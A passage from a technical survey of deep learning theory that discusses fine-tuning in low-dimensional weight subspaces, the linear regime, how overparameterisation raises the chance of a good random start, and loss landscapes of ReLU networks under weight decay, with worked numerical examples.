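Earlier work had suggested that adaptation needs few adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed that fine-tuning in a low-dimensional part of weight space could work as well as changing all the weights freely.

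The linear law predicts part of this. Suppose the change must lie in a random k-dimensional subspace, so that Δ = Ba, where the k columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1. The equations become XBa = y, and for Gaussian features XB is again a matrix of independent standard Gaussians, now with k columns. An exact fit is therefore possible as long as k is at least n, but the solution is longer, by a factor of about

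√((p − n)/(k − n)).

With a million weights and 100 data points, the shortest solution within a subspace of k = 10,000 dimensions is ten times as long as the shortest solution in the full space. A solution therefore still exists when the weights are restricted to a small subspace, but it is farther away.

Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result in which a language model learned to solve maths problems by changing only 13 parameters. Thirteen unknowns can satisfy 13 arbitrary equations but not thousands, so an abundance of free dimensions cannot explain this result, and the model must already have contained most of the required computation.

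Few measurements exist of how the fine-tuning distance changes with model size, and the related evidence is indirect. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) finds that the largest gradients in fine-tuning tend to fall on small weights, and suggests that large models have enough spare weights to adapt without much change to the big ones, which probably hold features learned in pretraining. This evidence concerns which weights move rather than the total distance.

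Fine-tuning can leave the linear regime, but a developer can prevent this by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, according to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also bounds the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) measured how much weight updates during training change the signals inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The effect was about the same at every width in the hidden and output layers, but it shrank in inverse proportion to the width in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

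Training can change a neuron's output by an amount that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows, even though each weight hardly moves. For example, if a neuron has m inputs of size 1 and weights of size 1/√m, its output has size about 1. If training changes each weight by 1/m, with signs that match the inputs, the output changes by m × 1/m = 1. For m = 10,000, each weight moves by only 1% of its size, but the output changes by about as much as its original size. If the signs of the weight changes were random, the output would change by only about 0.01.

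A small relative move therefore does not show that a network is in the linear regime, where the relative move is about √(2n/p) and the features stay fixed. Random noise is also a poor guide to how far training moves the weights, because the noise would have to be 100 times as long as the trained change to affect this neuron's output as much.

### Starting from random weights

In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a certain condition, widening a network makes its random starting weights more likely to lie near a global minimum, a point where the loss is as low as possible. In their setting, the target function is itself a small network, the "teacher", and the loss is the error over all inputs rather than over a training set. "Overparameterised" here means wider than the target function requires, whatever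 the amount of data.

A network with a spare neuron can copy the teacher in many ways. For example, it can replace a neuron with output weight 10 by two identical neurons with output weights 6.6 and 3.4. Any other pair that adds up to 10 also works, so a single solution becomes a line of solutions.

Let Pₘ be the probability that random weights in a network with m hidden neurons give a loss of at most t. The bound is

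Pₘ₊₁/Pₘ ≥ 0.156 × A(m + 1)²(1 + 1/m)ᵐ(t/C)^(1/4),

where A is the sum of the absolute output weights of the teacher, and C limits how fast the loss grows in a direction that is almost flat. For A = C = 1 and t = 10⁻⁸, the right-hand side exceeds 1 from m = 15 onwards.

The derivation assumes one input, one output and one hidden layer. It also assumes that the starting weights are uniform between −1/√m and 1/√m, that the teacher's weights are small enough to fit in the wider network's range, and that t is small enough that the regions around different copies of a solution do not overlap. The narrower network must also have no spare neurons, so strictly the bound covers only the first neuron added. Sareen and colleagues state that the same pattern holds for more inputs and outputs.

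A higher probability can still be minute. If the matrix of second derivatives at the narrower network's minimum has determinant 1, their formula reduces to

Pₘ = (πmt/2)ᵐ,

which is about 10⁻⁹⁹ for m = 15 and t = 10⁻⁸. The bound guarantees that another neuron raises it by at least 5%. The resemblance to the linear law is therefore loose. Extra parameters help in both cases, but one result concerns the volume of good starting points and the other the distance to a solution. In experiments, wider networks also needed fewer training steps, which is a more practical benefit, although it does not measure this probability.

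Huang and Deng (2026) explain in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that wide networks usually have a large, connected set of exact fits. Unlike in a linear system, a straight line between two exact fits can pass through points of high loss.

With a small weight-decay penalty, only the smallest-norm of these fits are global minima. For a linear model, the penalised loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent finds from any start. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that reaching a global minimum is much harder to guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks.

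They divide the weight space into regions according to which neurons are active on which data points. With n data points in d dimensions, nearly every region contains a global minimum, and no worse local minimum, if the number of neurons is at least of order

min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ),

apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 data points in ten dimensions, this is 10³⁰ neurons. Without weight decay, an earlier result needs only about n/d neurons, or 100 here, to make regions with bad local minima rare.

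Some global minimum uses at most n + 1 active neurons, each active on its own pattern of data points. A region is sure to be favourable if its neurons include all of these patterns. When the patterns are drawn at random from a very long list, the network must be enormously wide to include a particular n + 1 of them. An example with perpendicular data points shows that this width requirement is not an artefact of the proof.

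Training may not find the shortest solution even when the landscape is favourable. Boursier and colleagues give an example in which small starting weights lead to an exact fit with few active neurons but a longer weight vector than necessary. Their landscape result is mainly relevant for large starting weights. It also counts all regions equally, although Gaussian starting weights are more likely to fall in large ones. In their experiments with Gaussian starting weights, less extreme widths were sometimes enough.
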